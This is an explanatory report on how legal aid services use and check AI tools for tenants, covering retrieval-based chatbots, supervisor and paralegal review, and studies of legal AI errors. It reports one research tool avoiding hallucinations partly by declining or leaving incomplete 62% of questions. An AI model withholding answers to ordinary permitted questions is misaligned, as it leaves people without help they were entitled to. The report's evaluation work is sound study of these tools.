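# Human review of AI legal-information tools for tenants: errors, safeguards and escalation

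## What AI legal-information tools do and where people check them

An AI legal-information tool is a program that answers questions about the law, or collects the facts of a legal problem, in ordinary language. Legal aid organisations, advice charities and courts offer these tools to tenants who face eviction, disrepair or a dispute over a deposit. Some also use them to help their own staff. Most current tools run on a large language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and produces answers by predicting likely words. This lets the tool respond sensibly to a loosely worded question, but it can also give a wrong deadline in the same confident prose as a right one. An organisation that runs such a tool therefore has to decide where a person will check its output.

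### Why legal services organisations use them

Far more tenants need help than lawyers can serve. In US jurisdictions that do not guarantee tenants a lawyer, an average of 4% of tenants have one, compared with 84% of landlords, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Tenant Right to Counsel* (2026). US legal aid organisations that receive federal money through the Legal Services Corporation (LSC) turn away 49% of eligible applicants, about 1.8 million people a year, for lack of resources. That figure covers all civil problems, but housing is the most common and made up 35.7% of the cases these organisations closed in 2025, LSC reported. In England and Wales, 41% of people have no housing legal aid provider in their area, according to a Law Society figure cited in Property118's *Tenants could face homelessness without free legal advice* (2026).

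Legal aid hotlines have too few staff for the calls they receive. *How K&L Gates And NC Legal Aid Use AI* (Poggio, 2026) describes a North Carolina hotline that at one point received over 300,000 calls a year, for an organisation with fewer than 200 lawyers. Paladin's *Triage, Referral, and Intake the AI Way* reports that in Virginia, seven paralegals and two attorneys handle roughly 18,000 calls a year and callers wait up to two hours. Many of these calls raise the same few questions, and the main argument for using software is that it can answer them outside office hours, in several languages and for many people at once.

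### One question, from the tenant to the answer

A tenant might ask a legal-help tool, "I got a three-day notice, what do I do?" Many such tools would answer using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system finds relevant passages in a knowledge base and the model then writes an answer from them. The knowledge base is the set of documents the organisation has approved for the tool to use.

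The question leaves out most of what matters, including the state, the date and the reason for the notice. In California, for instance, a three-day notice can demand overdue rent, demand that the tenant stop breaching the lease, or simply tell them to leave, and it comes before any court case. Tenants often give even less detail. Staff in North Carolina told Poggio of people who type only "I'm being kicked out. What do I do?" A well-built tool asks a follow-up question at this point rather than guessing, as a badly built one does.

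The software then searches the approved documents, which it has already cut into short passages. It has indexed each passage by its words and by an embedding, a list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings close together. It indexes the tenant's question in the same way and ranks the passages by how well they match. Word matching finds passages that share a phrase with the question, such as "three-day notice", while the embedding helps when a tenant writes "kicked out" and the guide uses the term "unlawful detainer".

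The software then combines the top few passages, the tenant's question and the system prompt into a single text for the model. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator writes and the user normally does not see. The model drafts an answer from the combined text. It does not simply copy the passages, so it can still drop an exception or join two rules that do not belong together. Finally, the software sends the draft, perhaps with links and a phone number, straight to the tenant if the tool is public-facing or to an adviser if it is staff-facing.

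*Train, Retrieve, or Both?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) tested how much the search step helps with questions about residential tenancy law in Ontario, Canada. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 27 real questions and was scored on whether it cited the right provision, with half marks for the right section but the wrong subsection. Without the search step, the model scored zero, and 81% of its citations were to provisions that do not exist. With the search step, it invented none, but the paper states that this follows from the study's design, which allowed the model to cite only what the search had found. The score rose to 0.44 out of 1, and to 0.48 for a version with extra training.

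Their explanation of the remaining failures applies to any RAG system:

score ≤ (share of questions where the search finds the right passage) × (chance that the model picks it, once found)

When the system retrieved ten passages per question, the right provision was among them 89% of the time. For the other 11%, the model tended to cite a neighbouring provision on a similar topic. Even when the search found the right provision, the model often picked the wrong passage or left off the subsection. These results are preliminary. One question changes the score by almost four points, and nobody had yet verified the answer key by hand. The model is also much weaker than the OpenAI and Anthropic models that the North Carolina service uses. A stronger model should choose better among the passages, but it still wouldn't receive any that the search missed.

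Asaria and colleagues count a citation as a hallucination only if the provision does not exist. The term usually covers any statement a model presents as fact that is false or that its cited source does not support. By that definition, a real section number attached to the wrong rule is also a hallucination, and software that only checks whether the section exists will miss it. Hallucinations of this kind also appear in court papers. Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* covers a US litigant without a lawyer whose opponent alleges that ChatGPT wrote her briefs. She cited "Carr v. Gateway" as a 2013 federal ruling on employee benefits. A case of that name exists, but the Illinois Supreme Court decided it in 2011 and it concerned consumer protection.

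An accurate answer can also go further than the organisation intended, by giving legal advice instead of legal information. Legal information means general statements about law and procedure, such as what a three-day notice is and what a landlord must do after it expires. Legal advice is a recommendation about what a particular person should do, such as paying the landlord by Thursday or staying put because the notice is defective. Most tools for tenants are meant to give only information, partly because the law limits who may give advice. This is hard to do in a conversation, because the follow-up questions that make an answer more useful also fit it more closely to one person's case.

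### From an intake call to a recommendation and a note

Other tools carry out intake rather than answer the tenant's legal question. Intake is how a legal services organisation learns about a person's problem and decides whether it can help. At the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino, in California, a staff member does this in a 20- to 30-minute interview that involves more than 30 eligibility rules. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Legal Aid Intake & Screening AI* (2025) describes a plan by students and the society's staff to hand part of that work to a model. Their prototype was a text chat, but the Virginia service is piloting much the same sequence by voice.

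The caller describes the problem in their own words, and the system prompts them for their county, household size and income. Ordinary coded rules can process those three answers because each has a definite cut-off, while the language model processes the description. If the caller reports an eviction for unpaid rent, the model generates a question about whether they have received court papers or only a pay-or-quit notice, since a tenant with court papers has a lawsuit to answer.

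At the end of intake, the tool produces a recommendation and an intake note. The recommendation says that the applicant probably qualifies, probably does not, or needs a person to look at the case. The note records what the applicant said and the key dates, and may flag a lockout as urgent. In the San Bernardino design, staff receive the note with the full transcript, check eligibility again and make the decision. The society's lawyers insisted that only a person may turn an applicant away.

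By contrast, the housing intake tool that Steenhuis and Westermann (2024) piloted in Missouri, described in *Getting in the Door*, shows its recommendation directly to the applicant. The wording is cautious ("you probably qualify"), and the page warns that the AI can be wrong and gives a number to call for a full intake. Even so, a mistaken "no" could discourage someone from going further before staff know they asked for help.

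### Where people can check

People can check a tool's work at three points, and each point catches different errors.

**Approving the source material** happens before any tenant asks a question. At Bay Area Legal Services in Florida, people wrote the knowledge base, mostly at a sixth-grade reading level, according to Law360's *Fla. Legal Nonprofit Launches AI Tool To Bridge Justice Gap*. Correcting one page improves every later answer that draws on it, but the pages need continual updates because notice periods and court forms change. Approved sources also don't guarantee correct answers. The Ontario system drew on the official text of the statute and still earned less than half the available marks.

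**Review before use** means that a person checks an output before anyone acts on it. This is the strict sense of "human in the loop", and the San Bernardino plan for intake notes is an example. It is the only check that can stop a wrong answer from reaching the tenant who asked, but it takes staff time and delays the answer. A tool designed to give instant answers at any hour cannot include it for ordinary questions, and a tenant with three days to act may not be able to wait for it.

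**Audit after use** means a person checks a sample of outputs the tool has already delivered. It is good at finding repeated mistakes, such as a wrong notice period that appears whenever someone asks about unpaid rent, but it often misses isolated ones, because an auditor who reads 2% of conversations has only a 2% chance of seeing any particular bad answer. By the time the auditor sees a bad answer, the tenant may already have acted on it, and the organisation cannot reach them if the chat was anonymous.

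Testing is separate from reviewing answers to real tenants, though organisations often describe the two in similar terms. Experienced housing attorneys tried to trick the Florida bot at its developers' request. For the North Carolina tool, lawyers at the firm K&L Gates write questions that users might ask and compare the answers with the source material. Both exercises improve the tools, but the answers they check don't go to tenants. When a supplier promises that lawyers review the output, it is worth asking which output they see and whether they see it before the tenant does.

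### What tenants do without such a tool

Most tenants do not have the option of a good housing lawyer, who would do better than almost any of these tools. The Legal Services Corporation estimates that low-income Americans get inadequate legal help, or none, for 92% of their civil legal problems. Other people ask a general-purpose chatbot.

The best recent evidence on how many people use chatbots for legal help comes from the UK. In September 2026, JUSTICE, a law reform charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, published what they call the first large-scale study of this use. According to JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, the researchers surveyed 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026 through Prolific, an online survey platform, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 1,428 reported a legal dispute in the previous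 two years, and 233 of them (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64.

The researchers asked the 233 people to share their conversations, and 77 did. Housing was a prominent topic, with questions about deposits, evictions and rent. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) quotes one tenant's prompt, which began "My landlord is claiming for all of my deposit" and went on to ask what to do. People also wanted draft letters, plain explanations of legal language, and reassurance.

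Only 6% of chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone. On average, chatbot users drew on 3.7 sources of help, against 1.9 for everyone else with a dispute. They were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%) but somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice or a legal advice helpline. Someone who cannot afford a solicitor has more reason to try a chatbot, so these figures do not show that chatbots are drawing people away from solicitors. They suggest that advisers will meet chatbot answers even if their own organisation deploys no AI tools. JUSTICE mentions anecdotal reports that advice services are already struggling with the volume of AI-generated documents people bring in.

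The study's one-in-six figure covers disputes of all kinds, not just those involving tenants. People who answer online surveys are probably more comfortable with technology than the average tenant facing eviction, and the 77 conversations are only the ones people chose to share. The study's main limit is that the researchers have not yet assessed whether the chatbots' replies were correct, or whether they helped or harmed anyone in their dispute. Malik (2026), in a commentary on the study, adds that a tenant may learn that an eviction is unlawful and still have nowhere to get help.

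In autumn 2023, students working on a Stanford Legal Design Lab study (2024) interviewed 43 people in the US, gave them a fictional eviction notice and watched them consult ChatGPT, Bard or Bing Chat. The chatbots sometimes invented organisations and cases, and often gave incomplete lists of rights with no sign that anything was missing. Models have improved greatly since then, so those errors are a poor guide to current ones, but people's behaviour may have changed less. Participants entered 1.6 prompts on average, and one typed only "renters rights". Their average trust in the tool rose from 2.3 to 3.4 on a scale from 0 to 6 after a single session, although nobody had confirmed that the answers were right. Several who said they did not trust the chatbot still assumed that specific facts from it were correct, including the number of days in a notice period.

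A legal aid organisation's own tool should do better than a general chatbot in some ways. It can draw on approved text for the tenant's jurisdiction, staff can audit its answers, and it can refer the tenant to a person. But tenants have good reason to trust a legal aid organisation more than a general chatbot, so they may be less likely to check a notice period that appears under its name.

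## Choosing whether a tenant or an adviser sees the answer first

Whether a tenant or an adviser sees a chatbot's answer first determines which mistakes anyone is likely to catch. Tenants can often tell that the chatbot has misunderstood their situation, but usually can't tell that a notice period is wrong. A supervising lawyer will probably spot the wrong notice period, but has only a short summary of the tenant's situation to go on.

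Caddy, an assistant for advisers at Citizens Advice in England and Wales, sends its drafts to a supervisor. HANA, at the Legal Aid Society in New York City, gives its drafts to a paralegal who is on the phone with the tenant. LIA in North Carolina, Bailey B. in Florida and Roxanne in New York City answer the tenant directly.

### Caddy: a supervisor approves the draft

Citizens Advice is a national charity with a network of about 250 local charities. In 2025–26 it gave one-to-one advice to 2.4 million people, who had an average of more than six problems each, according to Citizens Advice's *All our impact*. A trainee adviser may have to deal with rent arrears, benefits and energy debt in one conversation. Trainees who got stuck used to message a supervisor, but as demand grew, supervisors could not keep up and clients waited longer. The local charity for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford,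 in Greater Manchester, built Caddy to relieve them. The UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) then helped turn the prototype into a tool other offices could use.

Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* sets out the workflow:

1. The adviser hears the client's problem and types a question into Caddy, inside the office software they already use.
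2. Caddy searches GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance, then drafts an answer with links.
3. A supervisor reads the draft, edits it or adds context in a text box, and presses thumbs up or thumbs down.
4. After a thumbs up, the adviser receives the answer along with anything the supervisor added.
5. The adviser explains it to the client in terms that fit the client's situation.

Two people therefore see the answer before the client hears it, and one of them knows the law well. But the supervisor never speaks to the client. In England, a tenant who shares a home with the landlord has much weaker protection from eviction than most tenants. If the adviser's question doesn't mention the shared home, the supervisor may approve an answer that is correct for most tenants but wrong for this one. Vague or incomplete questions produced worse drafts in the pilot, and the team planned to train advisers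 to write better questions and to have Caddy ask follow-up questions.

Unusually for a legal-help tool, Caddy has been tested in a randomised controlled trial, which compared advisers using it with a control group. According to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*, the pilot ran for four to six weeks in six local offices, and the results cover more than 1,000 calls in which advisers used Caddy. The government's own very short summary, *Caddy*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives no group sizes and does not state whether the trial randomised individual advisers, calls or whole offices. If it randomised whole offices, there were only six, so ordinary differences between them could explain much of the result.

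Supervisors passed 80% of Caddy's drafts without revision. This approval rate doesn't measure accuracy, although Stanford Law School takes it to mean that Caddy gave correct answers eight times out of ten. At that rate, supervisors would change 20 of every 100 drafts. If every change fixed a real error but supervisors noticed only half the errors, then 40 drafts were wrong, and 20 of the 80 approved answers were still wrong. If supervisors caught every error and half their changes only improved the wording, then 10 drafts were wrong and all the approved answers were correct. Both cases produce the same 80% figure, so separate specialists would have to grade a sample of the approved answers to distinguish them. Neither Citizens Advice nor i.AI appears to have published such a check.

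Advisers with Caddy were about twice as likely as the control group to say they felt confident in their advice, and 1.5 times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem. DSIT shortens the second result to "more likely to resolve client issues", but UKAuthority's account shows that advisers were judging their own work. A wrong answer would probably also make an adviser more confident if a supervisor had approved it. None of the published results describe what happened to clients afterwards.

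The accounts disagree about how much time Caddy saved. DSIT says it took about four minutes to draft, check and return an answer. Stanford Law School reports that response times fell by 50%, from ten minutes to four, but that is a 60% fall. Baker (2025), in *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half*, reports that the average phone call fell from eight minutes to four, which is a 50% fall. Baker's figure may also describe response times, because if the answer alone took four minutes to arrive, a four-minute call would leave no time for conversation. On either baseline, advisers got a checked answer several minutes sooner.

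As far as the published accounts show, the trial also had no comparison group of advisers who used Caddy without a supervisor's approval. The results therefore apply to the tool and the supervisor together, and they don't show how much worse the advice would have been if advisers had received the drafts directly.

By July 2026 more than 40 local offices were using Caddy and over 70 more were on a waiting list, according to i.AI's page *Building better frontline services*. The aim is to reach all 250 offices. The rollout has been slower than Citizens Advice planned, since it had expected to go national in 2025. i.AI also reports a 90% approval rating from advisers, which shows that they like the tool and is separate from the 80% of drafts that supervisors approved.

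The same page describes Caddy as sending answers for human checks "when needed". In March 2025 supervisors still reviewed every draft before it reached an adviser, according to *Building Caddy*, an interview-style account from the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations. i.AI does not explain who now decides that a check is needed, or whether the practice has changed or only the wording. An office that plans to adopt Caddy should ask, because the trial tested the version in which supervisors approved every answer.

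Some advisers in the pilot wanted to approve answers to low-risk questions themselves, so a change of this kind would not be surprising. They could reasonably argue that an experienced adviser can follow a link and confirm how a tenant finds out which scheme holds their deposit faster than a supervisor can respond, leaving the supervisor more time for harder drafts. Citizens Advice was exploring this option for experienced advisers only. But someone has to decide that a question is low-risk before anyone has checked the answer, and a tenant asking about a deposit may also have an eviction notice. It would help to know which topics accounted for the 20% of drafts that supervisors changed or rejected, but the published results don't include a breakdown.

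Citizens Advice has also considered a bank of vetted answers that advisers could use without further review, and that might later support a chatbot for the public. Supervisors would then check each answer once instead of every time Caddy used it. This would save a lot of work, but vetted answers can go out of date. In England, an answer about "no-fault" eviction notices that was right in March 2025 would have been wrong by May 2026, when landlords could no longer issue new ones. Caddy would also have to match each new question to the right stored answer.

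Approving every draft makes most sense where advisers are new and questions range widely, as they do at Citizens Advice. It also keeps responsibility for the advice with accredited supervisors, if the organisation has them, which is why SCVO says Caddy fits the UK's accreditation scheme for immigration advice. The main drawback is that the service still can't answer more questions than its supervisors have time to check.

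### HANA: a paralegal decides, and asks about listed topics

The Legal Aid Society, which provides free lawyers in New York City, runs the Housing Justice Helpline for tenants who don't have a lawyer to take on their whole case. Fifteen paralegals and three supervising attorneys answered about 17,000 calls in a year. The calls averaged more than 45 minutes, partly because paralegals had to search a 180-page manual or wait for a supervisor to reply in a chat. Students at Columbia Law School worked with the society to build HANA, the Housing Access Navigator Assistant. The fullest account is *Generative Artificial Intelligence with a Human Touch* by Johnson, the professor who led the project, so it is an insider's view.

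Suppose a caller asks whether the landlord can evict them for keeping a dog. The paralegal types the question in general terms, and HANA drafts an answer from the society's approved material on New York City's Pet Law, including the conditions and exceptions. If the paralegal then learns that the caller lives in public housing, they can ask HANA about that too, and it gives the housing authority's policy, which allows one registered dog under 25 pounds if it is not a prohibited breed. A tenant using a chatbot alone might never mention public housing, because they would have no reason to think it mattered.

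Johnson gives a more serious example of the same problem. Tenants in New York City who receive court papers for unpaid rent often give their answer orally to a clerk, who typically asks why they didn't pay. That question won't bring out most of the possible defences. A trained paralegal knows what else to ask, but the clerk and the tenant may not.

HANA uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and most of its legal guardrails are written instructions. The system prompt instructs the model to use only the uploaded files and to address only legal issues. HANA must first list the issues the caller's facts raise, then give advice in under 100 words and link to any useful guides. It must copy a disclaimer word for word into emails to callers.

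Another instruction tells HANA to compare each question with "Supervisor Triggers", a document written by the society's housing experts. If the question raises a listed topic, HANA displays a notice in bold, and the paralegal has to consult a supervising attorney before giving advice. In one of Johnson's examples, a question about rent arrears and the right to take over a lease also mentioned a disability, which is on the list. Columbia University's *AI for Justice* (2025) gives domestic violence as another trigger. Choosing the right topics is hard, and the model must also recognise them, which it can do only if the paralegal has typed in the relevant fact. A paralegal who hears something worrying can ask a supervisor without waiting for the notice.

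Staff may not enter information that would identify the caller. The society has also stopped OpenAI from using the conversations to improve its models, and HANA keeps no memory from one session to the next. These rules protect tenants' privacy but give the paralegal more work. For instance, the paralegal can't paste in an eviction notice that shows the tenant's name and address, and may lose or change a date when summarising it.

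The society's housing experts check HANA's accuracy every week, and supervising attorneys review it monthly and quarterly, according to Columbia University. These checks happen after HANA has been used, though the helpline could call back a tenant if it has their contact details. The developers also tried to make HANA fail by asking questions such as what to do after stepping on a rusty nail, or how a tenant could evict her landlord.

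During the rollout, paralegals used HANA to help more than 1,200 callers. The average call length fell by about 30% in the testing phase. Now 32% of callers receive a follow-up email in their preferred language, and the society hopes to raise that share to 85%. A staff member who speaks the language checks each translation before it goes out. If calls averaged 45 minutes at the start, a 30% cut would save about 14 minutes per call. The same staff could then take up to 43% more calls, assuming they spend all their time on the phone. But Johnson reports no control group, and staff who volunteer to test a new tool may work faster than their colleagues for other reasons.

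Johnson writes that approved sources and weekly checks have greatly reduced the concern about hallucinations, but gives no accuracy figure or count of errors before or after. Columbia University reports that the developers tested HANA on ten questions, from simple to very complex, but gives no score or other accuracy figure. Even ten correct answers would prove little, because a tool that gets a quarter of questions wrong still has about a 6% chance of answering ten in a row correctly.

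HANA suits a helpline that already has experienced staff. The person who reads the draft can also question the tenant, and most callers don't have to wait for a supervisor. The risk is that a busy paralegal accepts an answer that is plausible but wrong. With any staff-facing tool, it is hard to tell how well reviewers detect errors under pressure.

An experiment at England's Department for Education suggests that the reader's expertise matters a great deal. *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026), by the consultancy dxw, describes three months of work on an assistant for a central team of experts who answer questions from regional staff. The assistant was good at finding the relevant part of long national guidance but couldn't answer questions that depended on local circumstances, so the experts had to be able to add that knowledge themselves. dxw concluded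 that users need to be able to recognise inaccurate answers, and that assistants seem less useful when their documents cover many parts of a complex subject. It also found that an authoritative style with links to exact sections worked for the experts but less well for generalists. dxw was describing its own project and gives no error rates, but its findings are relevant here because most tenants would not be able to recognise an inaccurate answer.

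### LIA, Bailey B. and Roxanne: the tenant asks directly

Public-facing tools send the model's answer directly to tenants, who usually can't tell whether it states the law correctly. The organisation therefore has to do nearly all its checking before tenants ask or after they have read the answer.

Legal Aid of North Carolina runs LIA, the Legal Information Assistant, which answers from source material the organisation has approved. People at Bay Area Legal Services in Florida wrote Bailey B.'s knowledge base in plain language. Housing Court Answers, a non-profit that helps New York City tenants without lawyers, offers Roxanne for questions about repairs and supplies its guidance. A narrow subject like this is easier to write for and keep up to date. Courts have also built public tools, including the Alaska court system's chatbot.

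The K&L Gates lawyers who test LIA are volunteers, so Legal Aid of North Carolina gets expertise it would struggle to pay for. But unlike a Caddy supervisor, they don't see a client's answer before the client does, and their tests are only as realistic as the questions they write. A lawyer might write that a tenant received a notice for unpaid rent on a certain date, when many real tenants would give far less detail. The lawyers who tried to trick Bailey B. could have found many weaknesses without learning how often it fails in ordinary use. No accuracy figures for LIA, Bailey B. or Roxanne on real tenants' questions seem to be public.

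The main reason to accept these limits is reach. A staff-facing tool helps only the people who get through to a member of staff, and many don't. AdviceUK's *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (September 2026) includes a poll of UK adults in which 31% of those who had looked for free, independent advice reported at least one problem for which they got no help, had not yet received any, or waited longer than a month. Advice that takes a month may be useless to a tenant with a short notice period. In a separate survey of AdviceUK's members, 51% of responding organisations had turned clients away in the past year because they lacked capacity.

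The same poll found that 81% of adults think AI can't replace a human adviser for complex or sensitive problems. If an AI tool contradicted an independent advice service, 47% would follow the service and 12% the tool. AdviceUK represents advice organisations and has an interest in these results, but they are plausible. They don't show that people would rather wait a month for an adviser than get an answer from a chatbot immediately. In the same poll, 35% of adults had already used a general AI tool for advice or information about problems such as money, benefits, housing or legal issues. For these people, a legal aid organisation's chatbot may well replace a tool with no approved sources.

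The team that built Caddy has moved in this direction too. Citizens Advice's *Conference Awards Shortlist 2025* (2025) includes Sparky, its chatbot for energy questions, which answers the public at any hour and passes complex queries from vulnerable users to an adviser. The team had offered it to 15 other local offices and was discussing with the national charity how it might contribute to a "client facing Caddy". The award entry calls Sparky's system "human-in-the-loop", but an adviser sees only the questions that Sparky escalates, and ordinary answers go to the client without prior review. The entry gives no figures on how often Sparky escalates a question or how often it fails to escalate one when it should.

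A randomised trial in the UK may provide better evidence on public tools. The Centre for Homelessness Impact is testing a chatbot that uses material from Shelter, Citizens Advice and the government to give personalised housing advice and draft letters to landlords or the council. The researchers will measure whether people with access to it are less likely to reach the point where a council owes them a legal duty because they are homeless or at risk of homelessness. This outcome is much closer to what tenants care about than call length or adviser confidence. However, a council normally records a duty only after someone has asked for help, so a chatbot that wrongly put people off applying would also lower the number. The researchers will therefore need to know what happened to people who never applied.

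### Weighing reach against mistakes

The published evidence can't show which of these arrangements produces the fewest wrong answers, because none of the services has a published accuracy figure that would allow a comparison. An organisation can still work out how harmful a wrong answer would have to be for a smaller, better-checked service to be the right choice. As an invented example, suppose that a staffed helpline can answer 1,000 tenants with 99% accuracy, a chatbot can answer 10,000 with 90% accuracy, and tenants who reach neither get no help. The chatbot would give 8,010 more right answers and 990 more wrong ones, so it would do more good overall only if a wrong answer did less than about eight times as much harm as a right answer did good.

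The best arrangement depends on the question as well as the organisation. A chatbot is clearly worth having for questions about how to request a repair inspection, where a mistake might waste an afternoon. But a mistake about the last day to respond to an eviction lawsuit can lose the case, so eight to one may be far too low for those questions. A legal aid group could let the public ask a chatbot about repairs and court locations, and send anyone with court papers or a notice to a paralegal who uses a tool like HANA. This only works if someone answers the phone, so if the helpline has a two-hour queue, the chatbot should at least give the tenant the court's contact details and tell them to confirm the deadline that day.

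Software is a small part of the cost in any of these arrangements. The Columbia team began HANA with a few ChatGPT accounts at $20 a month, well before it won the Legal Aid Society a $1.1 million prize. Caddy's first prototype took about four weeks, and the sturdier version took about a year at roughly two days a week, with people giving up their own time. Both teams have reused or shared what they built. The main cost is staff time, whether spent approving drafts, talking to tenants or keeping the source material correct.

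| | Supervisor approves drafts (Caddy, as tested) | Paralegal uses the tool (HANA) | Tenant asks directly (LIA, Bailey B., Roxanne) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reach** | Clients who get through to an adviser | Callers who get through to the helpline | Anyone in the area who can get online, at any hour |
| **Cost** | Adviser time on every case and supervisor time on every draft | Paralegal time on every call; attorney time on listed topics and regular audits | Writing, testing and updating content; little staff time per answer |
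| **Delay** | About four minutes for a checked answer, after any wait for an adviser | Little for most drafts, after any wait for a paralegal; longer if a supervisor must help | Almost none |
| **Who can correct an error** | The supervisor, then the adviser, before the client hears it | The paralegal before the caller hears it, with a supervisor on listed topics | Only the tenant, at first; staff can correct the content for later users |
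| **Evidence** | Randomised trial, published only in summary; 80% of drafts approved unchanged; accuracy not measured | Calls about 30% shorter in testing; no accuracy figure | Tests by lawyers; no accuracy figure for real tenants' questions seems to be public |

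## Recognising the ways answers to tenants go wrong

In early 2024, the two largest US legal publishers were advertising RAG-based research tools for lawyers, claiming that they avoided hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools with 202 questions about US law, which they registered publicly before seeing any results, and graded every answer by hand. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about one in three. Later papers still cite that range, 17% to 33%, as the error rate of legal AI.

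The study defines hallucination broadly, to include both false statements and citations that do not support the answer. Companies sometimes define it much more narrowly. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" citations, which was true only in that its links led to real documents.

A tool can also lower its hallucination rate by giving fewer complete answers. On 62% of the questions, Ask Practical Law AI refused to answer, did not address the question or left out its sources, and the study classed these responses as incomplete rather than hallucinated. Nearly half of the remaining answers were hallucinations.

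These rates are out of date, since the companies have had more than two years to change their tools. They also never described ordinary use, because the researchers chose hard questions, such as points on which federal appeals courts disagree. The findings about causes remain more relevant. The tools listed the documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could compare them with the answers. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations. Poor searching contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's, so a better search engine would have helped Lexis more.

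Errors can also start in the source documents. If an approved page gives an outdated notice period, the tool can find the right page, copy it accurately and still mislead the tenant.

### Sources that do not exist or do not support the answer

A tenant in Ontario might ask how much notice a rent increase needs and get an answer that cites a nonexistent section of the Residential Tenancies Act. Sentences about tenancy law often end with a section number, so the model may supply one in the right format whether or not the section is real. This is the easiest error to check, because an invented section won't appear in a search of the official website. The same kind of error made the news when lawyers filed invented cases in court. A chatbot can just as easily invent a place to get help, as Alaska's court chatbot did with a law school.

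Court decisions cited in AI answers deserve more suspicion than statutes. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked every law and precedent in 189 answers by three older models and found that 66.9% of the precedents were false or misquoted, compared with 14.8% of the laws.

AI answers to everyday legal problems seem rarely to cite wholly invented laws. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, asked three models from late 2024 about problems that people had posted on Reddit, setting each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney in turn. Only 0.5% of the 900 answers cited a law that did not exist. Far more cited a real law but gave the wrong section or misstated what the law said.

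In one California example, the model correctly said a landlord had 21 days to return a deposit but cited subsection (g)(1) of the statute instead of (h)(1). The researchers classed this as a minor error, and it would probably not harm the tenant. Renumbering can cause this kind of error, because a model trained on the older text will give the old letter. In more serious cases, the cited section has nothing to do with the claim. This often happens when the search returns a passage on a related topic and the model cites it for a rule learned imperfectly in training.

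To catch either kind, a checker has to open the cited passage and look there for the exact number or condition the answer gives. A working link to a page about deposits isn't enough. Magesh and colleagues consider these errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to notice.

### Law from the wrong place or the wrong year

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of an answer that relies on a California trial court's order in a housing dispute in British Columbia, Canada. Even if the order is real and the answer describes it correctly, it doesn't bind anyone in British Columbia. The tool's search can confuse two places because their rules on notices may read almost identically, and the problem is worse when tenants don't say where they live. The relevant rule may also be local,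 as when New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly said landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers.

The usual sign that an answer relies on the wrong jurisdiction's law is that it names no place. Another is legal vocabulary from elsewhere, such as "unlawful detainer", California's term for an eviction lawsuit, in an answer to a tenant in London.

Models are also more accurate about the law in some places than in others. The models in Curran and colleagues' study cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales 32 times, and the lawyers marked every summary as wrong to some degree, compared with 39% of summaries for Australia's national employment law. Curran and colleagues suggest that models learn less about laws that fewer people write about online, though they did not test this. Good results in one state are weak evidence that a model will be accurate in another.

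A tool can apply the law of the right place but use an outdated version. If a tenant in England asks in June 2026 whether the landlord can issue a new "no-fault" notice, a model that learned from older web pages may wrongly answer yes. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) gives some idea of how often models keep old versions. The study put 59 questions to each of five models about EU laws, internet standards and scientific papers that had received official corrections, without giving the models any documents. Of the 127 answers that committed to one version, 57 (45%) gave the erroneous one. Only one of the 295 answers stated that the model did not know.

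Giving the model current documents should help a great deal to prevent outdated answers, but it doesn't always prevent them. In the Stanford study, Ask Practical Law AI applied a test for abortion restrictions that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. All three articles it cited discussed the overruling, and one mentioned it in the title. For housing answers, a checker should look for the date on the source page and compare any notice period, form number or fee with the current official text. An answer that gives no date for a recently changed rule needs the same check.

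### True answers that leave something out

A California tenant might write that the landlord has given them "eviction papers". The tool might reply that a notice is not a court order, that the landlord may not change the locks, and that only a sheriff can carry out an eviction, after the landlord wins in court. All of this is true, but if the papers include a court summons, the tenant has only days to file a response and can lose the case by default if they don't. The answer leaves this out, and its reassuring tone makes the tenant more likely to miss the deadline.

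Most published error rates would not count this kind of omission. Magesh and colleagues counted partly complete answers as correct, and a method that checks each statement against a source cannot detect a missing one. A reviewer who only reads the answer can miss the omission too. It is easier to spot with a short list, written in advance, of what an answer on the topic must contain. For eviction papers, the list would include whether a court case has started, the deadline, the event it is counted from and what happens if the tenant misses it.

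Some omissions begin when software splits the source documents into passages. A guide may state a rule in one paragraph and the exception in the next, and if the split falls between them, the search may find only the rule. Barua, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *CiteGuard-RAG*, tested different passage lengths in a system that answered questions from 18 US housing-law documents. The system scored 98.3% on their accuracy measure with 600-token passages (roughly 450 words), 92.3% with 400 tokens and 93.8% with 800. They explain that short passages can break up a legal rule and long ones add irrelevant text. A length limit, such as HANA's 100 words, may also lead the model to drop an exception.

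Other omissions occur because the tenant leaves out facts. For *LexPilot* (2026), 16 undergraduates read the facts of real Chinese civil cases for two minutes and then wrote from memory to a legal assistant. The eight law students included 86.6% of the facts that experts considered important to the dispute, while the other eight included only 68.1% in messages that were almost as long. This was a small study of students describing somebody else's problem, but its results fit what advisers report about tenants. A tool that takes questions by voice may also mishear a date.

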